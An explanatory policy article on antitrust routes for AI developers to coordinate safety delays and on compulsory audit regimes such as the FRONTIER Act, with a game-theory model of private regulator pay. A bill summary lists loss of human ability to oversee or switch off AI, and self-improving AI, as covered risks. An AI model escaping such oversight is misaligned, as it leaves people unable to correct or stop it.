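A company that wants more than a meeting can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its plan, and the Department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

A letter is useful if the plan is clear and the companies have time. It doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs, although courts may find the agencies' views persuasive. The Department can also change its mind if the conduct turns out to be harmful. Getting an answer often takes months, which is Just Security's main complaint, and an engineer who finds an urgent flaw in a rival's model cannot wait that long.

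But the delay is partly a choice. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about Covid-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and in early April the Department cleared a joint effort by medical distributors. The Department could make the same promise for requests about AI safety without any new law.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) protects joint research. A court must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times those losses, and a successful defendant may recover its legal fees.

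Joint testing could fit within the Act, because it covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up their planned standards body, the body might face lower damages, but the companies would still be exposed to triple damages.

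Felstead points out that the NCRPA expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it cannot protect a joint pause. The act also suits formal ventures better than quick contacts between engineers. He proposes extending it to restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. This extension would give conditional delays a legal basis and protect the Safeguard Pact from the earlier example but not the Idle Pact, provided the reviewer could tell them apart.

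Felstead's other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information on cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. He thinks some AI safety research may already fall under it, but recommends an express exemption to remove the doubt. The agencies could also advise in new guidance that courts should weigh good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Guidance would be quicker but, like a business review letter, would not bind private plaintiffs.

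### What the experts told the Chamber of Commerce

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked antitrust experts whether companies that coordinate a slower release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several thought business review letters were the right tool, and one asked that the replies be "prompt (!)".

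Their reasons differed. One expert recalled industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expected Congress to write a rigid law that technology would soon make outdated, whereas an agency can withdraw guidance that is no longer useful. A third no longer trusted the companies at all and wanted the government to regulate models before release. At least one thought explicit coordination did require an exemption or guidance.

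One expert worried about agencies weighing safety against competition at all, which is the most awkward objection for supporters of guidance. In this expert's view, the 1978 engineers' case arguably forbids such balancing, and the agencies lack the expertise for it. If so, guidance can explain what is already lawful, but only Congress could legalize a naked agreement to slow development, however convincing the safety case.

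The survey shows what some specialists prefer and does not measure how much risk a developer faces in court. Still, a business lobby found strikingly little support for an exemption among these specialists.

### A bill with notice but no approval

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, with two sponsors in the House. The bill, which Just Security supports, covers six kinds of risk:

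- theft, distillation or weaponisation of a model by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
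- weak protection against unauthorised access, if it creates one of these dangers or one of the four countries is behind it.

Under the bill, companies could share information and help one another with these risks. They could also coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI, which goes well beyond the cybersecurity law the bill is modeled on.

A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk. This would be hard to prove because developers nearly always have commercial motives too. The company would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned. Before a coordinated delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department. The Department could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law, and the court could stop even a good-faith delay if it was reasonably likely to increase the risk.

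According to Just Security, these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. They are serious, but they mostly apply after the fact. Under section 708, an agreement needs the Attorney General's written finding before it takes effect, whereas this bill requires companies only to give notice of a delay. If the Justice Department lacked staff or interest, the delay could go ahead without anyone outside the industry having judged it. That would not count as active supervision under the standard in the dentists' case.

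A compromise could let companies share urgent warnings immediately and begin a short delay after giving notice. The delay would lapse after, say, 30 days unless the Department approved it in writing. Engineers could then act quickly, but an official would still have to decide whether a longer restriction was worthwhile.

| Route | What it offers | Main gap for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current view of a described plan | States and customers can still sue |
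| NCRPA | Rule of reason and, after notice, single damages | Limits on output |
| Cybersecurity law of 2015 | Exemption for sharing information on cyber threats | Most other AI risks, and any pause |
| Section 708 | Defence against federal and state antitrust cases | Needs the President to start it and the Attorney General to approve |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Defence for information sharing, assistance and delays | Not law; delays need notice but no approval |

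### Where Congress and the agencies stand

Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. Whether it becomes law depends on the final text the House and Senate agree on. Negotiators were almost finished in early December, when Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers had approved adding three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The full package could appear within days, according to the report. Approval of those measures does not determine whether the antitrust exemption will stay in the bill.

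The Justice Department and the FTC have moved slowly too. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked the public for ideas about a replacement, and they accepted comments until 24 April. Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) noted that the agencies had not said when or whether they would issue one. In September Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, but two months later the Chamber's experts were still asking for it.

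### Making the checks compulsory

If a law orders each developer to accept an auditor, the developers don't have to agree with one another, and the antitrust problem mostly disappears. Such a law can still fail if developers choose lenient auditors or nobody acts on the reports. Its success therefore depends partly on who accredits the auditors, who reads their reports and who can punish a breach.

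| Law or proposal | Who accredits the auditor | Who receives the report | Who can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (2025 draft) | The attorney general designates private certifiers | The legislature and attorney general get the certifier's annual report | The certifier can withdraw a certificate; the attorney general can withdraw the certifier's status |
| California AB 1405 (2025 draft) | Nobody; auditors enrol with a state agency | The audited company | The agency collects complaints and can pass them to other authorities |
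| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 draft) | An Under Secretary of Commerce licenses verifiers | The Under Secretary, with compliance audits also going to attorneys general and, after redaction, the public | Federal and participating state attorneys general |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | No licensing system; the European Commission can appoint experts | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission |

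SB 813 relied mainly on rewarding certified developers with some protection from lawsuits over injuries their models caused, so a certificate that was easy to get could have left victims worse off than no certificate. AB 1405 has the more modest aim of letting the public see who is working as an auditor, and enrolment does not show that an auditor is competent.

The European Union has a public authority monitor developers. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can test a model itself or bring in outside experts, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore act without a private auditor's report, but it needs enough skilled staff to recognise when a model needs investigating.

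### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the most elaborate American system. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two kinds of check, one of which avoids a weakness of the White House Accord.

Under the bill, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they were following their own published safety frameworks. As with Responsible Care, a company could pass by promising little and doing it. To address this, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and the largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if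 it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

Breaches would carry fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $30 million for a month-long breach. That is 0.15 per cent of its revenue for the year, which might not deter a company racing its competitors.

The Secretary's emergency powers could matter more. The Secretary could restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, broadly the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state what would end it, and the developer could ask for a hearing and go to court. These powers have the main features of a well-designed conditional delay, with a public authority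 making the decision instead of the developer's rivals. An order would apply only to the dangerous model, so other developers could continue their work.

Anthropic's own draft bill would make it harder for the government to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and that no other federal agency could suspend one. Requiring a judge's approval protects a developer against a careless or political order, but the ruling might come too late in a dangerous situation. The FRONTIER Act addresses both worries fairly well by allowing a provisional order that can then be challenged in court.

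The official in charge also needs some independence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this Under Secretary without a Senate vote, unlike the Department's other under secretaries. The paper calls this a likely drafting quirk, but an official chosen by one politician alone may find it hard to oppose that politician, or companies the politician listens to.

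Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the outline would place assessors on site, with access to internal models and staff, at any developer that had spent at least $5 billion on AI development in three years. Developers would choose their assessors at first. Once there were enough licensed assessors for a given type of risk, the Commerce Department would assign them, as the regulator in Gujarat did. If a developer failed to fix a problem, the Department could hold a hearing and then order it to do so.

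The revised version would also let states enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind, and was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. That would have left the public dependent on a single federal office. With several enforcers, a developer can't avoid enforcement by winning over one of them, though it may have to comply with several slightly different rules.

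None of this is law. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and she was considering going ahead without him. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session in January must be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the timing uncertain under a Republican president.

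### When rewarding private regulators fails

SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both rely on private bodies to do work that a government would otherwise do. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han examined this approach in *Both Eyes Open*, a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets". In such a market, the government sets safety goals and AI companies hire private regulators to check that the companies meet them. The paper models this with evolutionary game theory, assuming that companies and regulators gradually copy whatever behaviour is most successful.

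The paper warns that paying a regulator a bounty for every unsafe company it catches can discourage good regulators. Companies learn which regulators are careful and behave safely when a careful one is watching. That regulator then catches nobody and earns no bounty, even though its care is why the companies behaved safely.

Suppose, for example, that careful checking costs a regulator 2 and the bounty for catching a violation is 10. Companies behave safely under a careful regulator, so it collects no bounties and loses 2. They cut corners under a careless regulator, which still catches a fifth of the violations by luck and earns 2 on average. If regulators copy the more profitable behaviour, careful checking disappears.

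Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default, and withholding the payment only if the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Suppose this payment is also 10, and the government discovers half of the missed violations. The careful regulator earns 10 minus its costs, or 8. The careless one misses four violations in five and loses its payment for half of those, so it now earns less than the careful one, 6 on average.

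| Payment scheme | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 10 for each violation caught | −2 | 2 |
| 10 unless the government finds a missed violation | 8 | 6 |

This works only if the government can find out what the regulator missed. In the example, careful and careless regulators earn the same if the government discovers a quarter of the missed violations, and careless ones earn more if it discovers fewer. A government that sets up private regulators because it has no experts may therefore be unable to ensure that they work carefully. It would need at least a small team to repeat some of the tests, or to plant violations and check whether the regulators find them.

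The model is highly simplified, and nobody has tested it on real AI regulators. But its central assumption, that companies can tell careful regulators from careless ones, is plausible when the companies choose the regulator.

The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes something like the recommended incentive. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. A verifier could therefore protect itself by reporting problems early, and would gain nothing by waiting for a chance to expose the developer.

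The threat of revocation is weaker if there are very few verifiers. Suppose only three have licences and one of them fails badly. Revoking its licence could leave several developers without a verifier, so the Under Secretary might hesitate, and the verifiers would know this. The bill would have GAO report every year on the market for verifiers and on their independence from the AI industry. If those reports showed that the remaining verifiers couldn't take over the work of one that lost its licence, the licensing rule would deter very little.
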